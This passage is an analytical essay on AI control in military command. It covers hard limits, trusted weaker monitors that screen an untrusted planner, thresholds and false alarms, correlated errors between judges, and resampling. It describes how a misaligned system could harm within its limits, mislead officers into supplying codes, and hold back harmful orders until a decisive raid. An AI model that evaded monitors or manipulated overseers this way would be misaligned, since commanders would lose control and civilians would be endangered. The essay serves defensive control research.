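Hays calls the underlying principle the "always/never rule". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. The two demands conflict, because any check that can stop a false order can also stop a genuine one. Suppose an order must pass n independent checks, each of which lets a genuine order through with probability a and blocks a false one with probability d. A genuine order then gets through all of them with probability aⁿ, and a false one with probability (1 − d)ⁿ.

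With invented values of 0.99 for a and 0.9 for d, a single check passes 99% of genuine orders and 10% of false ones. Three checks pass 97% of genuine orders and 0.1% of false ones. But if jamming and casualties reduce a to 0.9, the same three checks pass only 73% of genuine orders. The United States compensates with spare channels and command posts, which are part of a very large apparatus. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, air and space systems supporting the president's authority over nuclear weapons.

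### Which safeguards commanders accept

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) proposes adapting nuclear safeguards to AI-run forces. Torges observes that human subordinates obey almost all orders, but they question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay carrying out a reckless one and may refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If machines that always obey replace them, a corrupt order at the top spreads through the whole force. The source could be a hacker, an officer staging a coup or a misaligned system. The danger grows as fewer people or machines come to control a decisive share of the force, so it doesn't require full automation.

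Torges sorts the safeguards into three groups. Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires authentication and secure communications. Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or machine can reach, and avoids giving them all the same weakness. Soundness of command checks orders from the top, either by requiring more than one party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

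Containment provides most of the protection against the colonel's system. Authentication would stop the system from forging her signature, but once she has made it a delegate, its harmful orders would also pass authentication. If it commands only the northern battery, it can misuse only 16 of the sector's 56 interceptors. Giving the southern battery to a second copy of the same model would weaken this protection, since both copies might have the same flaw.

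Torges claims that commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, which protect their own control, but often resist soundness, which constrains them. Such constraints usually need the commanders' agreement, so they may never be adopted. American nuclear command fits this pattern, because the two-person rule binds the crews but the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president's advisers must transmit and implement the order. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* adds that nobody has authority to stop the process once the president has given the correct codes.

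The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* recalls the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which some missile officers fail to turn their keys in a drill and the military replaces them with a computer. This removes the risk that an officer will hesitate, but that hesitation was also the last check on a mistaken order.

The history of permissive action links complicates the claim. The locks protected the president's control, so commanders should have welcomed them, yet the American armed forces resisted them for years because that control constrained generals in the field. The forces eventually accepted the locks, partly because they could spread locked weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without losing control of them. Commanders may therefore accept a constraint if it lets them do something that would otherwise be too dangerous.

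The colonel, similarly, will probably accept limits on her system, because she could not safely delegate anything to it without them. She is likely to be less keen on a rule that a second officer must confirm her own orders. But if the system does her planning and drafts the orders she signs, that rule is one of the few limits that would affect the system.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

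The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so it can put slow and expensive checks on that one decision. The order is also short, and is usually a choice among plans that staff prepared long before. In the colonel's sector, orders about lorries, radars and targets go out continuously. If the system issues 400 orders in a night and two officers spend three minutes confirming each one together, each officer needs 20 hours. If they confirm only the three most dangerous orders, they need nine minutes.

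The two kinds of order also differ in what happens when a check wrongly blocks one. Leaving a nuclear weapon in its silo on an ordinary day harms nobody, but if an interceptor stays on its launcher during a raid, the town may lose a power station. Nuclear planners do worry about failing to retaliate, though they face that risk only in an extreme emergency, whereas the colonel faces a similar one every time a drone approaches.

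It also matters that humans give nuclear orders. In the 2025 defence authorisation act, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checking orders and requiring positive human action to carry them out. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and operations, and giving nuclear uses lower priority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise finds that armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but not for nuclear decisions.

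The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is already entering nuclear systems before the necessary guardrails are in place. This may be compatible with Scharre and Depp's account, since they mention continuing work on cybersecurity for nuclear command, which is far removed from deciding to launch. Either way, these safeguards have no record of restraining an AI system with authority to give orders.

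Even for nuclear weapons, much of the recent progress has been in agreeing on principles. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, but Shanahan points out that the agreement is not binding. It is still closer to an instruction than to a limit on which orders a system can give. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

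The colonel can still require codes and a second officer, as with nuclear weapons, for the few orders that are discrete, hard to reverse and rarely urgent. The clearest example is firing on a crewed aircraft, though that may sometimes be urgent. These methods are too slow for most other orders, so she needs limits that a machine can check instantly.

### A set of limits for the air-defence sector

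The colonel's original delegation allowed the system to move up to 20 interceptors a night. The northern battery has only 16, so the system could empty it in one night. By the third night, it could have taken all 56 interceptors in the sector off their launchers without breaking the rule, because the rule limits each night's orders but not their cumulative effect.

A floor works better. If at least 12 interceptors must stay in the north and 24 in the south, the system can remove four from one battery and 16 from the other, so it can never take away more than 20 however many nights it has. The colonel might combine this with limits on the system's other powers:

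| Matter | Limit on the system | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and missiles | May order fire only inside the marked zone, using at most six interceptors per battery per night against drones | A fire-control computer at each battery, working from the battery's own radar |
| Crewed aircraft | May not order fire | Launchers that need one code from the colonel and another from a second officer |
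| Interceptor stocks | Must leave 12 in the north and 24 in the south | Loading crews, who check each order against a count that the system cannot edit |
| Radars | Must leave two of the three switched on | An interlock that prevents a second shutdown |
| Battery positions | May not order a move | Battery captains, who move only on a code from the colonel |

The limits on stocks and positions depend partly on people obeying them, because people load the lorries and move the batteries. The other limits are built into equipment, but they work only if the equipment has accurate information. If the AI system supplied the labels on the radar screen, it could label an airliner as a cruise missile, and the fire-control computer would allow the order. Each battery therefore has to classify targets from its own radar. Batteries can still misclassify targets, as Patriot batteries did in 2003 when they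 shot down allied aircraft.

### Harm within the limits

The system can still do harm by giving orders that are each permitted. Suppose a raid begins with 16 cheap drones. Without the limit of six interceptors a night, the system could fire one at each drone and leave the northern battery empty when the cruise missiles arrived. The limit would keep ten interceptors in reserve, but a misaligned system could still waste six a night, and every shot would look defensible because the drones were real.

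The system could also use the permitted radar shutdown to open a gap in coverage at the worst time, or send convoys by slightly slower roads. The colonel could tighten each limit, but no list of limits will cover every combination of harmless-looking orders, so a monitor has to score the permitted orders as well.

A system can also get around a limit by influencing people it doesn't bind. The system has no code for firing on crewed aircraft, but the colonel and the second officer do. If it reports that an unidentified aircraft is hostile and two minutes from the airfield, they may supply the codes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that failures in decision support can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control.

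A fictional vignette in Military Strategy Magazine shows how an officer might feel pressure to skip human verification. An AI system tells the officer that no verification is necessary and that each minute of delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42%. A newly arrived colleague remarks that the system was almost always right in training. The colleague is making the mistake of relying on a good record, though the story isn't evidence of how officers behave.

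Nuclear specialists have the same worry about their own, much stronger limits. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology and reports a concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if AI makes the human's information less reliable. The report gives a range of opinions and does not claim a consensus. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events, because it can enter through intelligence or conventional systems outside nuclear command. He would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

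With disclosure, the colonel would know which reports to doubt, but she would still need something to check them against. She could adapt the rule for nuclear warnings and require two sensors of different types, neither controlled by the system, to confirm a threat before anyone supplies a code. That would make it harder for the system to invent a hostile aircraft, but it would do little about advice that misleads more subtly, such as an accurate report of a real threat that leaves out a better way to respond.

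Limits cannot prevent harm by omission, because they only remove actions. If a cruise missile is heading for the town and the system gives no order to fire, it has broken no limit, and withholding a code from it would not have helped. Limits therefore serve the "never" half of the always/never rule but not the "always" half, which the system fails when it doesn't give a needed order.

The battery crew is the obvious fallback, but its inherent right of self-defence may cover only the battery. The colonel must therefore give the crews explicit authority to protect the town if no order arrives by a certain point in the missile's flight. This adds some risk that a crew will fire at the wrong target. The crews must also know that the missile is there, so they need a radar picture that the system doesn't control. Omissions that unfold over weeks are harder to guard against. If the system never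 asks for more interceptors, there is no particular moment when a crew would notice that the request is missing.

### Why commanders relax the limits

Limits block good orders as well as bad ones. Suppose the whole raid is coming from the south and the best plan leaves only four interceptors in the north. The minimum of 12 keeps eight more in the north, where they aren't needed, unless the colonel reads the plan and approves an exception in time. She can reduce this problem by approving some plans in advance, but she can't foresee every raid.

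As the system improves, a larger share of the orders that the limits block would have been good ones. Suppose the limits block 100 orders a month. With a mediocre system, 60 of those might have been good and 40 mistakes, while with a better one, 95 might have been good and five mistakes. The limits are worth keeping when (1 − g)h is greater than gb, where g is the share of blocked orders that were good, b is the average benefit of a good order and h is the average harm from a bad one. The average harm therefore has to be more than 1.5 times the average benefit for the mediocre system, and more than 19 times for the better one.

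The limits may still be worth it, since c includes the rare order that loses the airfield. The colonel can estimate g from her records, but she has no data on how often a misaligned system would issue such an order or how much damage it would do. She can infer from better performance that the system makes fewer mistakes, but she learns very little about its aims. She may therefore see a strong case for relaxing the limits even though the danger they guard against is as great as before, or greater because the system is more capable.

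Competition adds to the pressure. Torges argues that armed forces will automate to gain capability at lower cost, along with endurance and reliability, and that once an enemy has automated, they can be forced to do the same. If the neighbouring sector removes its minimum for interceptor stocks and stops more drones for six months, the colonel's superiors will ask why she still has a minimum.

She will find it hard to use experience to answer the officers who want to drop the floor. They can produce a log of the good orders it blocked, but nobody can log the betrayals it prevented, because a misaligned system that knows about the floor has no reason to attempt a betrayal that the floor would block.

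## Screening orders with a weaker trusted system

The colonel's limits still let through some harmful orders, such as those that waste six interceptors a night. Someone or something has to check the orders that the limits allow, and there are too many for people to read. If the colonel's general uses the same system in five sectors like hers, each with 400 orders a day, that makes 2,000 orders a day, or one every 43 seconds. A second AI system could read them all, but the general has to trust it. He will probably trust it because it is weaker, so this monitor will have to judge orders from a more capable planner.

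### How screening works

The untrusted system writes an order but cannot send it to the crews. It submits the order to the monitor, along with the order's purpose, the facts it relies on and the part of the approved plan it serves. For an order to move four interceptors south, for example, the system might report that the southern battery is down to 25, the eastern road is open, and the plan gives the town priority.

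The monitor checks the order against the rules, the plan and any reports that the untrusted system did not write. It then gives the order a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and a simple program compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the program sends the order to the crews. Otherwise it holds the order for an officer, who decides what to do with it.

Screening works only if the untrusted system cannot bypass the monitor, for example by sending orders directly to a battery. The monitor also has to check the stated grounds for each order, because a system acting to cause harm will supply convincing ones.

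### Forty alarms a day

Suppose one order in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of harmful orders (its detection rate) and 2% of sound ones (its false alarm rate). These figures are invented, but the two rates would be respectable for a real monitor.

Of 2,000 orders a day, an average of 0.2 are harmful, or one every five days. The monitor flags an average of 0.19 harmful orders and about 40 sound ones a day, so about one in 210 of the alarms the general's officers get is real. In general, if r is the share of orders that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is rD / [rD + (1 − r)F].

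Even a monitor that caught every harmful order would produce about 200 false alarms for each real one, because sound orders are so much more common. Its alarms would be more credible only if it flagged a smaller share of sound orders.

The monitor is still useful. A flagged order is about 47 times as likely to be harmful as an order picked at random, and the officers examine 40 orders a day instead of 2,000. Without the monitor, a harmful order would reach the crews every five days. With it, one gets through about every 100 days if the officers judge every alarm correctly, and more often if they are tired or hurried.

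The general can also move the threshold. If he lowers it, the monitor flags more orders of both kinds. The middle row of this table shows the case above, and the other two rows use invented rates for the same monitor.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful order missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 200 | 1 in 1,010 | every 500 days |
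| Middle | 95% | 2% | 40 | 1 in 210 | every 100 days |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 in 15 | every 17 days |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle means holding about 760 more sound orders for each extra harmful order caught, and lowering it from middle to low means holding about 20,000 more for each. Each step is worthwhile only if letting one harmful order through would do more damage than delaying that many sound ones.

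The general should use different thresholds for different orders. On a quiet night, little harm comes from delaying a convoy by an hour or sending it at a slightly bad time. But an order that takes a battery down to its minimum stock could lead to the loss of the airfield, and such orders are rare enough for an officer to review every one.

The average of one harmful order in 10,000 may also mislead the general, because harmful orders may not be spread evenly over time. A misaligned system might give only sound orders for months, then ten harmful ones on the night of a major raid. About one alarm in five would be real that night, but the officers would have spent months learning that alarms are almost always false. They also couldn't tell from the number of alarms that something was wrong. They would see about 49 instead of the usual 40, and chance alone produces a count that high on roughly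 one ordinary day in 11.

The general can estimate the monitor's false alarm rate from the orders that his officers clear. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because harmful orders are rare and he may never hear of the ones the monitor missed. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team plays the part of a model working against its operators and looks for ways to do harm despite the controls. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted harmful orders, its true detection rate for orders of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%, but it could be much lower for other kinds.

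### What a weaker system can check

Checking an order often takes less skill than writing it. A clerk who couldn't plan the defence of an airfield can still notice that an order sends a convoy across a bridge that engineers have reported destroyed.

Orders that break a rule are the easiest to catch. If the north must keep at least 12 interceptors and an order would leave 11, the monitor can detect the violation with simple arithmetic. Ordinary software can do this, but a language model helps when the rule is written in prose or the order is ambiguous.

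A weaker system can also catch false facts if it can check them against another source. Suppose an order lists 25 interceptors at the southern battery, but the loading crews counted 38. The weaker system can flag the difference without knowing how many interceptors the battery needs. If the untrusted system also compiled the stock count, the two figures will match and the check won't catch the false figure.

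Contradictions between an order and the approved plan take more understanding to detect. For example, the plan may require the middle radar to cover the northern approach until dawn, while an order submitted at two o'clock sends the radar's crew off for maintenance. The monitor has to detect that the radar can't do its job without the crew, but it doesn't have to evaluate whether covering the northern approach was a good idea.

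*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models make military decisions, limits its AI judges to similar checks. Experts in military law made the hardest judgments when they wrote the checklists, before the AI judges saw any answers. Three judges from different developers then check such things as whether an answer mentions a particular constraint, whether its targets follow the experts' priorities and whether the amount of force is within set bounds. *WARBENCH* limits the judges to these items because language models are weak at normative legal reasoning, which includes deciding what the law requires in a case that no checklist covers.

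Strategic merit is harder for a weaker system to judge. To tell whether a sound-looking plan is the best available, the monitor has to identify what a better plan would be, and a weaker system often can't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows the risk of using a model's own answers as the standard, by grading other models' multiple-choice answers against those of a judge model. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

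Suppose a monitor worked out its own order and flagged anything different. It would pass the untrusted system's orders when they repeated the monitor's mistakes, and hold them when they were better than the monitor's. If a general had bought the stronger system for its unusual ideas, his officers would spend most of their time reviewing the best ones.

### Feints, sacrifices and withdrawals

Some good orders look like sabotage. A feint, for example, is a move meant to make the enemy expect an attack or a convoy in the wrong place. Suppose the untrusted system orders eight lorries carrying empty missile crates down the eastern road at dusk with their radios on. If enemy drones follow them, the real convoy will get through in the west. If the enemy is not fooled, the colonel may lose eight of her 30 lorries for nothing.

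The monitor can check that the crates are empty and that a real convoy is leaving by another road. It cannot tell whether the enemy will believe the feint, and a brilliant planner could submit exactly the same order as a treacherous one. The colonel can make the monitor's task easier by approving a deception plan before the raid, when she has time to judge its merit. The monitor then only has to check whether the lorries match the plan.

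An order and its immediate result may reveal little about the order's value, as the fighting in Crimea in 1942 shows. According to *Active Defense, South*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Eastern Front, the German commander Manstein sent an inexperienced tank division to attack in the north on 20 March. He lost 32 tanks in a few hours and had to explain the failure to Hitler. But because of the attack, the Soviet command worried more about its northern flank and moved more troops there. When Manstein broke through in the south in May, the March attack had served as an unintended feint.

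The monitor can check a little more when the untrusted system orders a deliberate sacrifice. Suppose an enemy missile is homing in on the middle radar, and the system orders the crew to keep transmitting. Three more minutes of tracking would let the southern battery shoot down most of the raid, but the crew may die. The monitor can confirm from the battery's own radar that the missile and the raid are real, but it may not be able to tell whether another sensor could have tracked the raid instead. Orders that knowingly put a crew in such danger should be rare, so the colonel can have the program hold all of them for her to review, whatever their score, if there is time.

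The hardest orders for the monitor to screen are withdrawals with little explanation. Suppose the untrusted system asks a colonel for the code to move a battery away from an airfield, and the only reason it gives is that the position is no longer safe. The system may have learned of a coming strike from an intercepted message that the monitor isn't cleared to read, or it may be trying to leave the airfield undefended. The monitor can check the order only against the existing plan, and the order departs from that plan in either case.

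Holding up an order to withdraw can also do serious harm. On 10 May 1942 the Stavka, the Soviet high command, ordered its armies in eastern Crimea back to a prepared line. Vasilevsky, a senior officer of the Soviet General Staff, later claimed that the local command delayed the order for 48 hours and then organised the retreat badly. By 12 May it had lost control of the battle. *Active Defense, South* suggests that the command may have done somewhat better than Vasilevsky claimed, since its troops were already manning an intermediate line. Even so, a monitor that holds every retreat order as suspicious could lead to the destruction of the force it is meant to protect.

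These cases show why a single detection rate for all orders is misleading. With the general's original figures, the monitor is 47.5 times as likely to flag a harmful order as a sound one, so an alarm is strong evidence of harm. Suppose that for feints alone it flags 95% of the treacherous ones and 90% of the good ones. It is then only about 1.06 times as likely to flag a treacherous feint as a good one, so an alarm gives the officers almost no evidence of treachery. The general might never notice, because feints are too few to affect his overall figures much.

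### AI judges of wargames

Armies have long needed people to rule on moves that have no provably correct answer. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts that umpires of the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel used tables and dice in the 1820s. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations. Modern wargames use both methods, and a monitor could also combine fixed rules with judgement.

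Epstein compared AI judges on 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A player claims a chance of success for an action, the judge sets a difficulty, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines the result. He replayed every action with its original roll, so any change in outcome came from the judge. In one version the judge could adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, and in another it chose the difficulty freely.

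He then reran the same judges on the same actions. When they started from the rulebook, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of outcomes and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 6.1%. When they judged freely, Opus changed 15.9% and Gemini changed 13.5%. Even with the rulebook and the same instructions, the two models used their discretion very differently. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9% of rulings, and Opus kept it in 16.4%.

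These percentages do not apply directly to the general's monitor, because many of the actions were close calls, unlike most orders. The players also followed a script, and the exercise was not about fighting. Epstein measured only how much the rulings changed, so a perfectly consistent judge could still be wrong every time. Still, the result is a reason to anchor the monitor's score to fixed rules, especially if an officer will see an order only when its score crosses a threshold.

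The experiment also shows that similar totals can hide many disagreements over individual cases. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. The general's monitor could likewise produce 40 alarms every day while choosing largely at random which borderline orders to flag. He would find out by submitting the same orders to the monitor twice and comparing the results.

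Epstein cites the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the umpire "the dominant player" because the umpire decides what happens in the game. A monitor has some of the same power. If it holds every bold order and passes every cautious one, the force will fight cautiously, although neither the general nor the untrusted system chose caution.

### Shared mistakes and separate developers

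The monitor is most useful when it detects things that the untrusted system misses. CNAS warns that checking one model with another is reliable only if the checker is sufficiently competitive with the first model and independent of it. A model that meets both conditions is hard to find.

Kim and colleagues examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. On the second leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared designs.

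Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared wrong answers. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often on that leaderboard, and about seven points more often on the other. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

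More recent models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on choosing the better response in each of 400 pairs. The errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always erred together. Three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40 with one another, so using models from different developers did not make errors less correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

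If two models each err on a share p of cases and their errors have correlation ρ, the second errs on a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the cases that the first gets wrong. The three leading judges were each wrong on about 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, one judge would miss about 8% of another's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it misses about 60%.

Small open-weight models were much more independent of the leading models, with a correlation of only 0.07, which favours using a weaker model as the monitor. But the small models chose the wrong response about 34% of the time. Given both figures, a small model would miss about 45% of a leading model's mistakes, compared with 60% for a second leading model. It would also reject about 33% of the leading model's correct choices, while a second leading model would reject only about 3.5%. For the general's 2,000 orders, a small model would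 raise about 660 false alarms a day, compared with 70 for a second leading model.

Choosing the better of two responses requires judgement, so these figures are more relevant to assessing strategic merit than to counting interceptors. They suggest that the general should use a weak monitor mainly to check for broken rules, factual errors and contradictions, where its false alarm rate may be acceptable.

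Even a different kind of judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not have been real errors, since the human raters who set the standard sometimes disagreed.

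All these studies measured mistakes, but a treacherous order is deliberate. Shared mistakes still matter, because a system that knows what its monitor tends to overlook could take advantage of it. But the monitor might also share the untrusted system's aims. CNAS points out that developers are trying different methods of alignment, so a fault in one company's training may be absent from another's. An enemy who had tampered with one company's models would also have to tamper with the other's. None of the studies tested whether hidden aims are correlated. Buying from two developers is therefore sensible, but it is likely to protect the general more against shared aims and tampering than against shared mistakes.

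### The Red Army's political commissars

A human monitor would not share a language model's training, and the Red Army once used loyal human monitors throughout its forces. After the revolution it needed experienced officers who had served the tsar but did not trust them, so it placed political commissars alongside them to countersign their orders. The Soviet leadership dropped and restored this arrangement more than once. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) restored the commander's sole authority in August 1940, but the commissars returned eleven months later, after the German invasion.

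The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) made the commissar and the commander equally responsible for the unit's military tasks. The commissar was to support the commander's authority and exercise "rigid control" over the fulfilment of orders from above. According to Time's *World Battlefronts No More Commissars*, commissars checked officers' loyalty and honesty, kept up morale, ran study classes and helped with tactical decisions.

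A commissar with little military training was in a similar position to the general's monitor. He could see whether a regiment had attacked at the hour the high command had set. But if the commander wanted to retreat to a better line, the commissar might not be able to tell whether this was good judgement or treason. He could refuse to sign the order and perhaps lose the regiment, or sign it and give an assurance he had no basis for.

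In October 1942 the leadership abolished the commissars again. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) traced the system to "a certain distrust" of commanders and concluded that it could now hinder command of the troops and that it put the commissars in a false position. This explanation is partly propaganda, since it credits the change to Soviet success in a year of heavy defeats. But the government had little reason to invent a complaint about its own system of control, so the complaint deserves some weight.

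The defeat in Crimea that May had shown that loyalty could not replace skill. Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political commissar, had been at the headquarters of General Kozlov, who had more men, guns and tanks than the Germans. The losses were 176,000, according to one Soviet account. Vasilevsky called Kozlov, Mekhlis and two of their colleagues "manifest incompetents". The battle is an imperfect test of commissars, because Mekhlis was unusually powerful, there as the high command's representative, and German air power did much of the damage. But it does show that adding a loyal supervisor to a poor commander may not improve the decisions.

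Supporters of such controls could reply that military efficiency was never the main purpose. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army; professional autonomy versus political integration* (1966) found that party leaders knew the controls harmed morale and efficiency but accepted this in exchange for detailed control over the army. The general might likewise accept slower orders in exchange for some protection against betrayal. Colton (1979) disputes that the Soviet leaders gained such control, arguing that the party's organs inside the army had few attributes of an effective means of control. If he is right, the army's long record of obedience is not evidence that the commissars kept it obedient.

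The comparison also fails in other ways. Commissars had to raise morale and share responsibility for winning, while a software monitor only has to score orders, which it can do in seconds and without the resentment a commissar could cause in a headquarters. But a commander knew that a commissar's bad report could end his career or his life, and nobody knows whether a comparable threat would deter an AI system. A commissar could also visit the front line and question the troops, whereas a monitor has only the reports it receives.

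The Presidium's main argument for abolishing commissars is also much weaker for an AI system. The Presidium held that commanders had proved their devotion in battle and so no longer needed commissars. Soviet officers had risked their lives in that fighting, and many had died, whereas a misaligned system loses nothing by fighting well at first.

The commissars had meanwhile learned more about war, and the Presidium ordered the army to appoint more of the best-qualified ones as commanders. The general may similarly be tempted to improve his monitor until it can judge a feint or an unexplained withdrawal. By then it might be capable enough to command the sectors itself, and its weakness would no longer be a reason to trust it.

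## What to do with a suspicious order

When an alarm flags an order as suspicious, the colonel has to decide what to do about it. The general's monitor raises about 40 alarms a day across five sectors, so she gets about eight, and only about one alarm in 210 is real. She can ask the system to write the order again, hold the order while somebody checks it, or hand the decision to a fallback, such as her own staff.

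### Asking the system again

A language model chooses each word or word fragment partly at random, so the same request can produce different orders. When the colonel resamples, she sends the original request again with no record of the first attempt, so the first order can't influence the new ones. A second opinion, by contrast, comes from another model or a staff officer. Resampling can show that an order was a fluke, but it can't reveal a mistake or an aim that affects every response to the request.

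If a share q of the system's draws in a particular situation would be harmful, k fresh draws are all harmful with probability qᵏ. At 5%, two draws are both harmful 0.25% of the time, so the colonel will almost always have at least one sound order to choose from. At 90%, two draws are both harmful 81% of the time, and she would need 22 draws to bring the chance that all of them are harmful below 10%.

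The colonel also has to recognise a sound order. The simplest procedure is to redraw until the monitor passes one. With the general's monitor, which flags 95% of harmful orders and 2% of sound ones, an order that passes has about a 0.3% chance of being harmful if 5% of draws are harmful. If 90% are, the chance is 31%. If every draw is harmful, the monitor still misses one in 20, so a harmful order will probably have passed within 14 draws. These figures assume that the monitor's misses are independent between draws. Even so, she should probably stop after two or three redraws and treat repeated alarms as a reason to look elsewhere for an answer.

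A system that wanted to lose the airfield tonight would probably try to do so in all five draws, because every draw starts from the same situation. The colonel therefore can't take agreement as proof that an order is sound. If all five draws move the northern battery, the system may be responding to a real warning in the intelligence reports, but it may equally have misread those reports or be pursuing an aim of its own.

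The request also has to stay the same. Chupilkin found that one sentence about a test made all 20 models less willing to start a war. If the program adds that the last order looked suspicious, the system may become more cautious too, and a harmless second order would be little evidence about the first. The colonel might still use the second order, since she needs a harmless order tonight, but she shouldn't conclude from it that the first was a fluke.

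### How much honest answers vary

To interpret a disagreement between draws, the colonel needs to know how much a loyal system's orders would vary from one draw to the next. The closest evidence comes from wargames in which researchers gave language models the same crisis many times.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model play eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, running each of three starting situations ten times per model. Runs with the same starting situation diverged, and in some of them the escalation score of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rose by more than half in a single turn. In the scenario without an initial conflict, nuclear escalation made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, but each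 run had hundreds of actions, so there were 1.2 nuclear escalations per run on average. Resampling deals well with an act that rare, provided the model also rarely chooses it in the situation where it occurs.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models by letting them answer in their own words, because models that choose from a list can look more consistent than they are. The models advised a president 20 times in each simulation of a crisis over Taiwan. The researchers scored each pair of answers for difference in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping in synonyms gave 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they took 0.25 as a sign of a real difference. All five models exceeded it. In one pair of answers, which scored 0.73, GPT-4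 first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, then recommended spending $200 million on speeding up automated defences.

Answers became more alike when the researchers asked about one specific incident instead of the whole crisis, probably because there were fewer sensible ways to respond. So the colonel may find that orders for a single convoy vary less than plans for a whole night. Lowering the randomness setting also helped, but even at zero, rewording the request without changing its meaning produced answers that differed in substance.

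Newer models also give different answers when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 questions, based on 151 scenarios by international relations experts, to eight models five times each, shuffling the answer options on every run. On questions about escalation, all five runs agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A colonel who treated any disagreement among five runs as a warning would have held 57% of the answers to escalation questions, although nothing suggests that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

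Agreement depended heavily on the subject. All five runs matched on 99% of questions about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, but on only 65% of those about arms control. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models ten times for ratings in healthcare cases, and the typical model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. None of these studies tested orders for lorries or interceptors, so the colonel would have to measure her own system's consistency.

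She would also want to compare it with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers and set no acceptable level of consistency. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) included human participants and found that the actions Qwen and Grok chose varied more in severity across scenarios than the actions people chose. But that comparison covers different situations, so it doesn't show how often an officer would change an order if asked again about the same situation.

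An extreme act can be rare in one model and common in another. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the nation was already winning and didn't need to launch. Each model made that decision 30 times in English. The last column below is the launch rate squared, which gives the chance that two independent samples from the same model would both choose to launch.

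| Model | Launched | Two draws would both launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | about 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 16% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 28% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% |

With only thirty runs, Haiku's true launch rate could be from about 1% to 22%, and GPT-5.2's could be as low as 88%. The game also made launching the surest way to win and didn't mention civilians, so the figures are weak evidence of what these models would advise in a real war. They do show that resampling would nearly always produce an alternative when Haiku launches, and almost never when GPT-5.2 does.

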